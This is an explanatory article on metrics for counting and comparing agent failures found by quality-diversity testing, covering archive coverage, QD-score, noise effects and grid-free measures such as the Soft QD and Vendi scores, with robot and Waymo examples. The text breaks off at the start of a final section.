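# Measuring the diversity and distinctness of discovered agent failures

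## What makes two agent failures different

An artificial intelligence agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts until a task ends. Developers look for an agent's weaknesses by running it in many situations and collecting the runs that go wrong. Automated search can find hundreds of these failures, but a hundred failures may come from one flaw or from twenty, so counting the flaws requires a rule for when two failures are different.

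### Agents, failures and defects

Some agents are trained policies, such as those that land simulated spacecraft or play video games. A policy is a function, usually a neural network, that takes an observation and outputs an action. Developers often train policies by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network so that its actions earn more reward. Other agents are language models that use tools to edit files, run commands and browse websites. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a language model plus a harness, the surrounding software that manages the model's context, the order of execution and the end of the run.

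A test case, or scenario, is one setting of the environment or task in which a tester runs the agent. For a driving policy, it might be the positions of the other cars; for a language-model agent, an instruction and a folder of files. A failure is one run in which the agent violates its task specification, for example by crashing or not delivering a required file. A defect is a flaw in the agent that causes failures, and one defect can cause many. The root cause of a failure is the condition whose removal would prevent it. It can be a defect in the agent or something outside the agent, such as an impossible task or wrong information from a person.

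The literature does not use the word "fault" consistently. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) defines a fault as the root cause of a failure. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) uses "faults" as shorthand for the starting situations from which a policy fails. A hundred faults in this second sense are a hundred failing test cases, and a single defect could cause all of them.

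### How a search fills an archive

Quality-diversity search keeps the best example found for each kind of behaviour, whereas ordinary optimisation looks for one best answer. *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a six-legged robot, for which one search can find gaits that lead forward, backward, left and right. That search varies the robot's controller. In agent testing, the agent stays fixed, the search varies the test case, and "best" means the most severe failure.

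Each run yields a severity score and a descriptor, which is a set of numbers or labels describing the kind of behaviour the run showed. Mazouni and colleagues tested a policy for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land on a pad. Their descriptor was the craft's horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touched the ground. They measured severity by the policy's total reward over the run, with a lower total counting as more severe.

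The results go into an archive, usually a grid of cells over the descriptor values. MAP-Elites, one of the most widely used algorithms of this family, picks a test case from the archive, alters it slightly, runs the agent on the altered version and looks up the cell that matches the new descriptor. If the cell is empty, the algorithm stores the new run there. Otherwise, it keeps only the more severe of the two runs, which is called the cell's elite. Researchers report the share of filled cells, called coverage, as evidence of variety.

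Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, searched for weaknesses in TiZero, a set of policies that had trained for 45 days to play eleven-a-side football in a simulator. They archived scenarios in grids that divided the pitch into 160 cells by the position of the ball, with a separate grid for each of 51 comparison players (48 earlier versions of TiZero and three bots built into the game). They measured severity as the margin by which the comparison player did better than TiZero from the same position against the same opponent, and kept the scenario with the widest margin in each cell.

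Samvelyan and colleagues analysed what happened in these scenarios and found that TiZero was ineffective near the opponent's goal, handled the offside rule badly and sometimes scored own goals. These weaknesses could not have been read off the grid, because the ball's position is part of the test case and is set before any player moves. Scenarios in two different cells are only guaranteed to differ in where the ball started.

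### Five senses of "different"

Two failures can differ in:

- their starting conditions, that is, the test case in which the agent ran;
- the agent's behaviour on the way;
- the final outcome, such as a crash or a missing file;
- the root cause;
- the repair that would stop them.

Two failures can differ in one of these respects without differing in the others. Even identical starting conditions can lead to different outcomes when the environment is partly random. In the football simulator, a shot from the same spot only sometimes goes in, so Samvelyan and colleagues ran each scenario four times and averaged the results.

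In Lunar Lander, quality-diversity search found failures that were more varied in behaviour but more alike in outcome than those from random testing. MAP-Elites filled nearly three times as many behaviour cells with failures as random testing did, yet the failed runs from quality-diversity search ended in states up to 30 percent closer together. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the policy first touched down in many different places and then struck the same edge of the terrain while gliding towards the pad. If they are right, these failures are of many kinds when grouped by first landing but about one kind when grouped by crash. Neither grouping establishes whether the policy has one defect in its gliding or several.

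In language-model agents, too, failures with the same outcome can have different root causes. If a required report is missing at the end of a task, the agent may have finished the computation and stopped without saving, or it may have tried to save and the write failed. Huang and colleagues point out that these cases need different corrections. Conversely, an agent that omits a spreadsheet export after analysing data may be making the same error as one that omits an export in another format after querying a database, even though the tasks are unrelated.

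Two failures can match in behaviour and outcome and still differ in cause, as a case from public roads shows. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's driverless cars stopped for school buses with flashing red lights and then drove on too early. Waymo gave its account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The software had features to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A 20 August release changed how the software predicted the movements of others, and afterwards a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes compute that it was in the way and proceed. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to this behaviour and updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November.

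On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, again stopped for a school bus that was loading children and again drove past while the bus's stop arms were out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, reports that the car had first sent a remote human assistant a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on. The Board had not yet determined a probable cause when it published the account in March. But the wrong answer is a condition that the recall report does not mention, and changing the rule about blocking other vehicles would not have corrected it.

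Cause and repair should be separate entries in the list because one repair could remove failures with different causes, as with this pair of failures. Better training for remote assistants would address the January incident but not the autumn ones. A rule that no car may pass an extended stop arm, regardless of its other calculations or a remote assistant's advice, could prevent both, provided the car recognised the arm.

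### Why causes and repairs are hard to establish

A tester can read the starting conditions, the behaviour and the outcome from the recording of a run. Testing a claim about a root cause or a repair requires changing something and running the agent again, because the claim is about what would have happened if some condition had been absent.

In ordinary software, the program's logic is written out as steps and branches, so a programmer can search through them for a faulty line to change. *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) contrasts this with neural networks, whose output depends on the weights between their neurons, which are set in training rather than written by hand. The paper adds that a wrong classification does not necessarily indicate a bug, since a statistical model cannot guarantee perfect accuracy. Some failures may therefore be part of a background rate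 of error, with no distinct flaw for a developer to find.

The visible mistake can also appear long after its cause. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) notes that a single failed step in a language-model agent can cascade into the symptoms an observer later sees. An agent that misreads a column heading early on may crash much later in a calculation that is itself correct.

A single collision may have several causes, even when the network is examined closely. *Understanding RL Vision* examines an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges buzzsaws and enemies to reach a coin. The agent failed about one level in 200. In one of those levels, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the character was in mid-air, the character drifted too far to the right, and the saw came back into view too late. The network had no memory, so it could not account for the saw while it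 was hidden. The agent also chose its actions at random from a set of probabilities, and the article describes unlucky draws as a common contributor to failures. Removing the enemy, which is part of the test case, might have prevented the collision, and so might adding a memory or drawing a different action.

*Understanding RL Vision* then edited the network's weights to blind the agent to buzzsaws. The share of levels lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 percent. With the unedited network and invisible buzzsaws, the share was 32.20 percent, so the edit had only partially blinded the agent. Further editing reached at most about half of full blindness before it damaged other abilities. The network evidently had more than one way of detecting a buzzsaw. If an ability can be spread over a network like this, a defect in that ability may be spread out too, and a phrase such as "the agent does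 not notice buzzsaws" describes the agent's behaviour but not where to repair the network.

Written explanations of failures need the same caution. Huang and colleagues had a language model explain why an agent failed, then built new tasks that kept the supposed trigger but changed its surroundings. Of the 119 explanations they tested, 48 described an error that did not recur in any of the new tasks. Some of these explanations may have been wrong, and others may have correctly described a difficulty specific to the original task. It was not possible to tell from the original transcript alone which explanations would apply to the new tasks.

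### A delivery robot with two defects

Defects can be counted exactly in an invented example, where the cause of each failure is given. A trained policy drives a delivery robot along pavements. Testers run a quality-diversity search and find 12 failures, all collisions, each from a different test case. The robot braked too late in 10 of them and did not detect an obstacle on its left in the other two. The 12 failures therefore come from two separate defects, and each defect needs its own repair.

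The archive is a 10 by 10 grid. One axis is the robot's speed one second before the collision, or before its closest approach to an obstacle if it hits nothing. The other is its distance from the kerb at that moment. Severity is the force of the collision. A robot that brakes late and a robot that has not detected the obstacle are both still moving fast one second before impact, so the two defects can have the same descriptor values. The descriptor also omits which side the obstacle was on.

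The 12 failures fall in 8 of the 100 cells. Both left-side failures share a cell with a more forceful late-braking collision, so the search discards them. It also discards two late-braking failures in other cells because worse ones fall in the same cells. All 8 elites therefore show late braking.

| What someone counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Starting conditions | 12 |
| Cells holding a failure | 8 |
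| Kinds of final outcome | 1 |
| Defects in the robot | 2 |
| Defects visible among the elites | 1 |

A reader who counts every filled cell as a separate defect will report eight defects. This is overcounting, or reporting one defect as several. A reader who studies the elites closely, sees late braking in each and concludes that the robot has one defect is undercounting, or reporting several defects as one. Studying the elites more closely cannot correct the undercount, because the archive no longer contains the runs that would reveal the left-side defect.

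### Who needs the count

A developer with the robot's archive would repair the braking but might then release a robot that still drives into obstacles on its left. To choose repairs, the developer needs to know which failures belong together and which defects have not yet been found. Mazouni and colleagues similarly argue that testers should look for informative and varied faults rather than as many as possible, since many inputs may trigger much the same car crash.

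Coverage can also mislead researchers who compare search methods. Suppose a second search of the same robot filled only five cells but kept one of the left-side collisions. It would have lower coverage than the first search, even though its archive would contain evidence of both defects.

Assessors, who depend on records compiled by others, often have to judge whether a repair worked. In November 2026, Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA had opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school-bus incidents had occurred after November 2025, when Waymo said that the software remedy was complete. NHTSA set out to assess the remedy and to determine what caused the later incidents, and the first task depends heavily on the second. If the later incidents share the original cause, the repair failed. If they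 had other causes, as the January incident in Austin seems to have had, the repair may have worked as Waymo designed it while other causes of the same dangerous behaviour remained.

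## What archive coverage and QD-score count

Researchers usually describe an archive by its coverage and its QD-score, the sum of its elites' severities. Both depend on how the search fills the cells and on settings the tester chose beforehand, so either can change a good deal while the agent and its defects stay the same.

### The MAP-Elites update, step by step

*A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2020) tested a robot arm that helps a person grasp a bottle. The person steers with a joystick, and the robot infers which bottle the person wants and moves towards it. Each test case set the positions of the bottles and five sideways deviations in a simulated person's steering. Severity was the time the robot took to reach the right bottle, and the robot failed if it took more than ten seconds. One descriptor combined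 the distance between the bottles with the total deviation in the steering.

MAP-Elites then worked as follows:

1. Draw 100 test cases at random and run the robot on each, entering every result in the grid by the rule in step 5.
2. Pick one of the filled cells, all with equal probability, and take its elite.
3. Shift the elite's bottle positions and steering deviations by small random amounts to make a new test case.
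4. Run the robot once on the new test case and calculate the severity and the descriptor.
5. Store the run in the cell for that descriptor if the cell is empty or its elite is less severe.
6. Return to step 2 until the search has used up its 10,000 runs.

Step 5 compares only severities, so the delivery robot's two left-side collisions dropped out of its archive. Because step 4 runs each test case only once, a stored severity may also depend heavily on chance.

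### Definitions and a worked example

Suppose that a grid has M cells and that fᵢ is the severity of the elite in cell i. Then:

- coverage = number of filled cells ÷ M
- failure coverage = number of cells that hold a failure ÷ M
- QD-score = Σ fᵢ, summed over the filled cells

An empty cell adds zero to the QD-score. This convention requires severities that are never negative, since otherwise a search could score higher by leaving a cell empty. Severities based on an agent's reward often are negative, and many researchers therefore rescale them first. Flageat, Allard and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Quality-Diversity Algorithms on Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning*, use the min-max form:

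normalised QD-score = Σ (fᵢ − f_min) ÷ (f_max − f_min)

Here f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest severities. In the formula, they come from the archive's own elites, but the paper's appendix uses a fixed interval wide enough for every method compared. Flageat and colleagues also report coverage as the number of filled cells, so readers have to check whether a coverage figure is a count or a share.

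The delivery robot's archive has 100 cells, of which eight hold elites with severities 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. Its coverage is 8 percent and its QD-score is 5.4. Failure coverage is also 8 percent, because the testers stored only collisions. If they had also stored harmless runs, with severity zero, in 52 other cells, coverage would have been 60 percent, but failure coverage and the QD-score would not have changed. High coverage may therefore mean only that the search reached much of the grid.

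### Changing the figures without changing the robot

Every row of the table below covers the same robot, with the same 12 logged collisions and two defects, and the rows differ only in how the collisions are archived and counted. The four collisions missing from the original archive each have a severity of 0.4.

| Bookkeeping | Cells holding a failure | Failure coverage | QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|
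| Original 10 by 10 grid | 8 | 8% | 5.4 |
| 20 by 20 grid | 12 | 3% | 7.0 |
| A single cell | 1 | 100% | 0.9 |
| Speed axis twice as long, cells the same size | 8 | 4% | 5.4 |
| Severities rescaled to the archive's own range | 8 | 8% | 3.5 |
| Only severities above 0.6 count as failures | 4 | 4% | 5.4 |

**Resolution.** On the finer grid, each collision gets its own cell. The count of failing cells and the QD-score rise, while coverage falls because the number of cells has quadrupled. The two left-side collisions also return to the archive, so a developer who reads the elites could now find both defects. This is luck, because a left-side collision and a more forceful late-braking collision with almost the same speed and distance from the kerb would share a cell on any grid of practical size. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues describe cell size as a user-set tolerance for deciding when two results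 are of the same type.

The number of descriptor axes has an even larger effect, because the number of cells grows exponentially with it. In the benchmark by Flageat and colleagues, the grid for a two-legged walking robot is 30 by 30, or 900 cells. The grid for a six-legged robot has six axes with five intervals each, or 15,625 cells. A hundred filled cells would be 11 percent of the first grid and 0.6 percent of the second.

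**Descriptor bounds.** Doubling the range of the speed axis by adding only speeds the robot can't reach halves its coverage, because the new cells can never fill. Real grids often contain such cells. *Dominated Novelty Search* (Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a walking robot whose descriptor measures how much of the time each foot touches the ground. Some combinations are impossible, such as neither foot ever touching the ground. The highest attainable coverage is then below 100 percent, and a tester seldom knows by how much.

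Bounds can also be too narrow. Fontaine and Nikolaidis tried, as one descriptor, an estimate of how rationally the person steered. The estimate has no upper limit. They capped it at 1,000, and elites piled up at that edge of the grid.

Coverage also depends on the choice of descriptor, as the random search in the same study shows. The search drew test cases uniformly, without regard to the archive, so the descriptor could not influence which situations the robot met. Random search covered 48.4 percent of the grid that combined the distance between two bottles with the deviation in steering, but 22.3 percent of the grid that used the rationality estimate instead of the deviation. The robot was the same, and the two grids had almost the same number of cells (2,500 and 2,525). Coverage was lower on the second grid because even a small deviation in steering tends to produce a low rationality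 estimate, which crowded the runs into one side.

Normalising severity to the archive's own range gives the mildest elites a score of zero. The delivery robot's two collisions of severity 0.5 then add nothing to the QD-score, as if their cells were empty. If the archive also held harmless runs, f_min would drop from 0.5 to zero and the normalised score would rise from 3.5 to 6.0, even though the search had found no more failures. Using the same fixed range for every archive avoids this.

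Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, searched for failures in models that score each step of a written solution to a mathematics problem. These models are not agents, but the archive works the same way. The search edited correct solutions so that the final answer became wrong, and it recorded a failure whenever the model scored the edited version higher than the original. The grid had 25 cells, one for each combination of five kinds of edit and five strengths.

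With the threshold at zero, a model from the RLHFlow project had failures in all 25 cells. Its largest score increase was 0.005 on a scale from zero to one, so a threshold of 0.01 would have reduced its failure coverage from 100 percent to zero. Another model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, had failures in ten cells, but its largest increase was 0.294. The RLHFlow model therefore looks much worse than the Qwen model by failure coverage at the zero threshold, although it looks much better by severity.

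A graph that Flageat and colleagues call an archive profile shows this dependence. It plots the number of cells whose elites reach a given severity against that severity. For the delivery robot, the count is eight cells up to a severity of 0.5, then six at 0.6, four at 0.7, three at 0.8 and one at 0.9. The area under the curve is the QD-score, 5.4. An archive with six elites of severity 0.9 would have the same QD-score, but its profile would stay at six cells up to 0.9 and then drop to zero. The profile therefore contains more information than coverage or the QD-score alone, although it still describes only the elites.

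### Why neither figure bounds the number of defects

An archive can have any number of filled cells with any number of defects. Suppose a robot has k defects and the archive's grid has M cells. The first defect causes a collision of severity 0.9 in each of n cells, where n can be anything from 1 to M. The other k − 1 defects cause only collisions of severity 0.5, all in a single one of those n cells. Once the search has found all these collisions, every elite comes from the first defect, so the archive has n filled cells and a QD-score of 0.9n whatever the value of k.

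A robot with a dead obstacle sensor could hit something at every combination of speed and distance from the kerb, so that a single defect fills all 100 cells. Alternatively, 20 defects could share one cell and leave only one elite. But if every failure has a single cause, n elites can display at most n defects.

In the robot arm example, one flaw caused failures that looked different. Fontaine and Nikolaidis found timeouts where the person steered erratically, which they had expected, and others where the person steered almost perfectly but one bottle stood directly behind the other. These failures lie at opposite ends of the steering axis, but in both, the robot stopped at the wrong bottle and stayed there. The code showed that the cost assigned to a bottle dropped once the robot's hand came near it, so the robot treated whichever bottle it was passing as the likely goal. Removing the term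 that caused this drop from the cost function let the robot reach the right bottle in both examples.

The test cases also contributed, because the simulated person pushed the joystick more weakly near certain points on the path, and a full push would have freed the robot. Still, a tester who counted the grid's two regions as two defects would probably have overcounted.

Evidence of undercounting is harder to find in an archive. In the study of scoring models, the search found 44 failures of the Qwen model, but these fell in ten cells, so the combined archive could keep at most ten of them as elites. Shihab and Afrin note that two edits in the same cell may differ substantially in meaning.

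Testers therefore need to keep the full log of failures as well as the archive. For each run, the log should record at least the test case, any random seed, the agent version, the severity and the exact descriptor values rather than just the cell. A tester can then rebuild the archive at another resolution or with other bounds without rerunning the agent. In the delivery robot example, the 20 by 20 grid recovers all 12 collisions when rebuilt from the log, but could show at most eight if rebuilt from only the eight stored elites.

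*Loreley* (Chen, 2026) describes a system that keeps such a record, but its purpose is to improve computer programs using quality-diversity search. The system stores every attempted version in a database with its measurements, including versions that fail their checks and never enter the archive. A valid version that is replaced by a better one remains reproducible. The system also recalculates its descriptor as versions accumulate, which moves the cell boundaries and forces it to rebuild the archive. It rebuilds only from the versions in the archive just beforehand, so a version replaced earlier does not return, even if it would now have a cell to itself. For agent failures, rebuilding from the complete log would be safer.

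### Failures that happen by chance

Partly random environments distort the figures further. Suppose a delivery robot collides in one run out of ten in some situation, with a severity of 0.9, and otherwise passes safely. The average severity is 0.09. If the search tries 20 near-identical versions of this situation, there is an 88 percent chance that the robot collides in at least one. If it does, the cell records a severity of 0.9. That one unlucky run would replace a neighbouring test case in which the robot collides every time with a severity of 0.5. MAP-Elites never reruns stored test cases, so the archive gradually fills with extreme outcomes.

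Flageat and colleagues measured the effect in searches for varied robot controllers, where the "lucky" results are controllers that scored above their usual level. They ran each stored controller 50 more times, averaged its scores and descriptors, and entered these averages in a new grid under the usual rules. They call the result a corrected archive. The loss is the share of the original figure that disappears:

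coverage loss = (coverage − corrected coverage) ÷ coverage

For a simulated four-legged robot, the losses reached 80 percent in both coverage and QD-score. At that rate, an archive with a reported coverage of 50 percent would have a corrected coverage of 10 percent. Random search found fewer controllers, but its percentage losses were smaller, probably because it has no rule that favours lucky runs.

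Grillotti, Flageat and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Bet on Luck Alone*, call the uncorrected version an "illusory" archive. They re-ran each controller 1,024 times and estimated the probability that a single run would land in the cell of the controller's average descriptor. For plain MAP-Elites on a four-legged robot, these probabilities added up to 13.44 on a grid of 1,024 cells, so if someone ran every controller in the corrected archive once more, only about 13 should land in their own cells.

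Agent testing has the same problem with the roles reversed, since the agent is fixed and a test case's result may be due to chance. Repeated runs are just as necessary, but averaging them can hide failures. If a delivery robot has a collision in one run out of ten, that is a serious failure, but the test case's average severity of 0.09 may be below the failure threshold. Averaging descriptors can also mislead. If half the collisions happen next to the kerb and half far out on the pavement, their average position is in the middle, where the robot may never have hit anything. Testers should therefore record how often each test case fails and keep the individual runs alongside the averages.

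### Comparing methods on a common grid

Two search methods may use different grids or none at all, so researchers compare their coverage by entering both sets of results in one grid, with the same descriptor, bounds, resolution, severity scale and failure threshold. Fontaine and Nikolaidis did this for random search and for an optimiser that looks for the single worst case, neither of which keeps an archive. They calculated the descriptor of every test case each method generated and used the results to fill what they call a pseudo-archive.

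A shared grid can still favour one method. If MAP-Elites searches on the same grid later used for scoring, its whole search goes toward filling the cells that are scored. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues avoided this by scoring all methods on a separate grid with cells around randomly placed points. They also ran a version of MAP-Elites that searched on the scoring grid, to show the best that a grid-based method could do.

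The later scheme counts only the results that a method still holds at the moment of measurement, whereas the robot-arm study's pseudo-archive would also credit a method for a failure it found and later discarded. The pseudo-archive is the natural choice for a tester who keeps the full log, since discarded failures are still available for study. A common grid removes the differences in bookkeeping between methods, but the number of cells is still only loosely related to the number of defects.

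### The Soft QD Score

In December 2025, Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, proposed a score that needs no cells. They compare each result to a lamp that lights up the descriptor space around it, more brightly if the result is better and less brightly with distance. For N failures with severities fₙ and descriptors bₙ, the brightness at a point b is that of the lamp with the strongest light there:

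v(b) = maxₙ fₙ · exp(−‖b − bₙ‖² ÷ 2σ²)

The Soft QD Score is the total brightness over the whole descriptor space:

S = ∫ v(b) db

The kernel width σ determines how far each failure's coverage extends. Adding a failure or increasing its severity never lowers S, and a new failure adds less the more of its neighbourhood is already covered.

The score is closely related to the ordinary QD-score. As σ shrinks towards zero, the pools of light stop overlapping, and S approaches the sum of their volumes. With d descriptor axes, each pool has a volume of fₙ(2πσ²)^(d/2). Hedayatian and Nikolaidis prove that S ÷ (2πσ²)^(d/2) therefore approaches Σ fₙ if all the descriptors are distinct. This is the QD-score on a grid fine enough to give every result its own cell. For the delivery robot's complete log, the limit is 7.0, which matches the score on the 20 by 20 grid rather than the original 5.4.

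Without cells, a tiny change in a descriptor can no longer push a failure across a boundary and change the count. But someone still has to choose σ, which affects the score much as cell size does. For two failures of equal severity f at a distance D from each other, dividing S by the same volume factor as before gives 2f·Φ(D ÷ 2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is a quarter of D, the pair scores 1.95f, almost as much as two separate failures. If σ is twice D, it scores 1.20f, not much more than a single failure.

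People must also still choose the descriptor. One defect with failures scattered across the descriptor space earns a high score, and a second defect with the same descriptors adds nothing unless its failures are more severe. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis credit Kent and colleagues with an earlier grid-free score, from 2022, which is suitable only for evaluation because its kernel is not smooth. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis's score can also guide a search, but the algorithm they built on it requires information about how severity and descriptor change with small changes to the input. Testers who can only run the agent and observe it do not have this information.

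### Visited, failing and repaired cells

Once developers start repairing an agent, "covered" acquires a further meaning. Shihab and Afrin separate three shares that a report on an archive can easily confuse:

- Visited cells are those in which the search has tried at least one valid test case.
- Cells with a verified failure are those in which the elite exceeds the failure threshold.
- Repaired cells are those in which, after a repair, an established upper limit applies to the severity of any remaining failure.

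Coverage counts the cells that the search reached, and failure coverage counts the cells where it found a failure. If a report gives only failure coverage, readers can't tell whether the search tried a cell without a failure many times or never reached it.

The third has a much stricter requirement. Retraining the agent on one failure from a cell does not repair the cell, because many other test cases in it may still fail. Shihab and Afrin propose a fresh search from independent starting points after the repair, but if that search finds no failures, the result is only evidence that the cell is safe. A true upper limit also needs an argument that covers the test cases nobody ran.

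Even a large share of genuinely repaired cells leaves the worst case open. Let ρ be the share of repaired cells and ε the upper limit on severity in them. Let U be the highest severity in any other cell, including any harm that the repair itself caused there. Then:

- at most a share 1 − ρ of the cells has a severity above ε;
- the average severity over all cells is at most ρε + (1 − ρ)U;
- the highest severity anywhere is at most the larger of ε and U.

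The first two limits tighten as ρ grows (as long as U is above ε), but the third does not depend on ρ and can't be improved, as an example shows. Suppose that every cell starts with the same severity and a repair reduces all but one to zero. With 100 cells, ρ is 99 percent and the average severity falls to a hundredth of what it was, but the worst severity does not change. Repairing a given share of cells therefore does not, in general, guarantee any particular reduction in the worst severity.

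Shihab and Afrin illustrated this on an artificial 24-by-24 grid of 576 cells. They knew the severity of every cell, and the highest was 1. They ran MAP-Elites on the grid, and at several points they set the severity of all the visited cells to 0.0167 and looked at the most severe cell left.

| Runs of the search | Share of cells repaired | Worst remaining severity |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 29% | 1.00 |
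| 500 | 55% | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 82% | 0.95 |
| 2,000 | 96% | 0.62 |
| 4,000 | 99.8% | 0.15 |
| 8,000 | 100% | 0.02 |

As coverage rose from 55 to 82 percent, the search covered more than 150 additional cells, but the severity of the worst cell did not change. If the worst severity had fallen in proportion to the uncovered share, it would have been about 0.06 at 96 percent coverage, a tenth of the actual figure. The researchers simply assigned the repaired values, so the test demonstrates the arithmetic, not how well retraining works.

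To put a limit on how severe the worst case could be, testers need to know how far any possible failure can lie from the nearest one they have examined, and how quickly severity can change over that distance. A share of cells does not provide either fact. The distance has to be between complete test cases, because descriptors omit details such as the side on which the delivery robot meets an obstacle.

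## Diversity measures that do not use cells

A tester who has kept the full log of failures can measure their variety without a grid. Some measures average the distances between failures, and others describe how evenly the failures fall into groups. The Vendi score combines both ideas. All of these measures require the tester to decide what makes two failures similar, and copies of one failure can distort the result. They describe only the failures in the log. Software testers have borrowed methods from ecology to estimate how many kinds of failure a search has missed.

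### Average distances

The simplest measure is the mean pairwise distance. For n failures, where d(i, j) is the distance between failures i and j:

mean pairwise distance = 2 ÷ (n(n − 1)) × Σ d(i, j), summed over all pairs

Mean pairwise distance is higher when failures lie far apart, so a search can raise it by collecting failures at opposite extremes. Suppose four failures lie on a line at 0, 0, 1 and 1. Two of the six pairs have a distance of 0 and four have a distance of 1, which gives a mean of 0.67. Four failures at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 have a mean of only 0.56, although the first set contains only two different failures.

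To calculate the mean distance to the nearest neighbours, the tester averages the distance from each failure to the k failures closest to it, then averages these figures over all failures. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues suggest this measure for descriptors with too many axes for a grid. Some search algorithms also use the figure for each individual result, called a "novelty score", to steer towards results unlike those already found.

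| Measure | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Distance to the nearest neighbour (k = 1) | 0 | 0.33 |
| Distance to the two nearest (k = 2) | 0.50 | 0.42 |

With k = 1, every duplicate has a neighbour at distance zero, so the ranking of the two sets reverses. With k = 2, the set with duplicates scores higher again, because each failure has only one copy and its second neighbour is at the far end of the line. With k = 3, the average includes all the other failures and equals the mean pairwise distance. The measure therefore penalises duplicates reliably only if k is no larger than the number of copies each failure has, and the tester may not know that number.

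Nearest-neighbour distance can fall when a search finds new failures. Two failures at 0 and 1 score 1.0, but adding failures at 1/3 and 2/3 lowers the score to 0.33, so comparisons are fair only between sets of the same size. The measure also may not reflect large gaps between groups of failures. With k = 1, failures at 0, 0.1, 10 and 10.1 score the same as failures at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

Both averages depend on units. If a tester records the delivery robot's distance from the kerb in centimetres and its speed in metres per second, distance will dominate both averages.

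### Entropy and the Gini-Simpson index

If the tester has already sorted the failures into groups, the shares of the groups are enough to calculate diversity. Let pᵢ be the share of failures in group i. The Shannon entropy is:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy, H, is easier to interpret as an effective number, exp(H), the number of equal-sized groups that would have the same entropy. The delivery robot's ten late-braking and two left-side failures, grouped by defect, have an entropy of 0.45 and an effective number of 1.57.

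The Gini-Simpson index is the probability that two failures drawn at random, with replacement, belong to different groups:

G = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

For the robot, G is 0.28. G is the mean distance over all pairs of failures, including each failure paired with itself, when the distance is 0 within a group and 1 between groups. With m equal groups, G is 1 − 1/m, so going from 2 groups to 4 raises it from 0.50 to 0.75, but going from 50 to 100 raises it only from 0.98 to 0.99. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) makes this objection to average dissimilarity, a common measure of the variety of molecules. Effective numbers avoid the problem because they double when the number of equal groups doubles.

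Duplicates affect these measures by changing the balance between groups. If the search found another 88 late-braking collisions, the robot's effective number would fall from 1.57 to 1.10. If it instead made eight copies of a left-side collision, each defect would have ten failures and the effective number would rise to 2.00. The robot has the same two defects in all three cases. An effective number partly reflects where the search concentrated its runs, and a defect that caused two failures may need repair as urgently as one that caused ten.

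It therefore helps to report the number of groups and their balance separately. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), which treats software testing as a search for species, measures balance by the evenness index H ÷ ln S, where S is the number of groups. Two groups of equal size have an evenness of 1, and two groups holding 90 and 10 percent of the cases have an evenness of 0.47. The robot's two defects have an evenness of 0.65.

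### The Vendi score

Entropy requires firm groups, but two failures may be only partly alike. The Vendi score allows for this by starting from the similarity of every pair. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a similarity function that gives 1 for identical failures and 0 for failures with nothing in common.
2. Enter the similarity of every pair in an n by n matrix, K.
3. Divide K by n and find the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of the result. These numbers measure the weight of each independent pattern in the matrix.
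4. Calculate exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ), counting 0 ln 0 as zero.

The eigenvalues are never negative and add up to 1, so they can replace the group shares in the entropy formula. For two failures with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s) ÷ 2 and (1 − s) ÷ 2. The score is 2 if s is 0, 1.75 if s is 0.5, 1.22 if s is 0.9 and 1 if s is 1.

For the delivery robot, let the similarity be 1 if two failures share a cause and 0 otherwise. The matrix K then has a 10 by 10 block of ones, a 2 by 2 block of ones, and zeros elsewhere. The eigenvalues of K ÷ 12 are 10/12, 2/12 and ten zeros, which gives a Vendi score of 1.57. The score equals the effective number from the previous calculation because this similarity groups the failures by cause.

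The Vendi score can detect differences in variety that the mean pairwise distance does not show. Suppose a tester records the obstacle's side (left or right) and the light (day or night) for each collision. Two collisions have a similarity of 1 if they share both features, 0.5 if they share one and 0 if they share neither. One search finds four collisions, one for each combination of side and light. A second search also finds four, but two are on the left by day and two are on the right by night. The mean pairwise distance, taking distance as 1 minus similarity, is 0.67 for both searches. The Vendi score is 2.83 for the first search and 2.00 for the second.

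Friedman and Dieng require the similarity function to be positive semidefinite, which guarantees that no eigenvalue is negative. Separate yes-or-no judgements of each pair can violate this condition. If a judge calls failure A the same as B and B the same as C, but A different from C, the similarity matrix has a negative eigenvalue and the formula is undefined.

As with the entropy formula, merging exact duplicates leaves the score unchanged only if the merged failure keeps their combined weight. If the tester deletes the copies and gives the remaining failures equal weight, the robot's score by cause rises from 1.57 to 2.

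*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the measure to a family with an adjustable order q:

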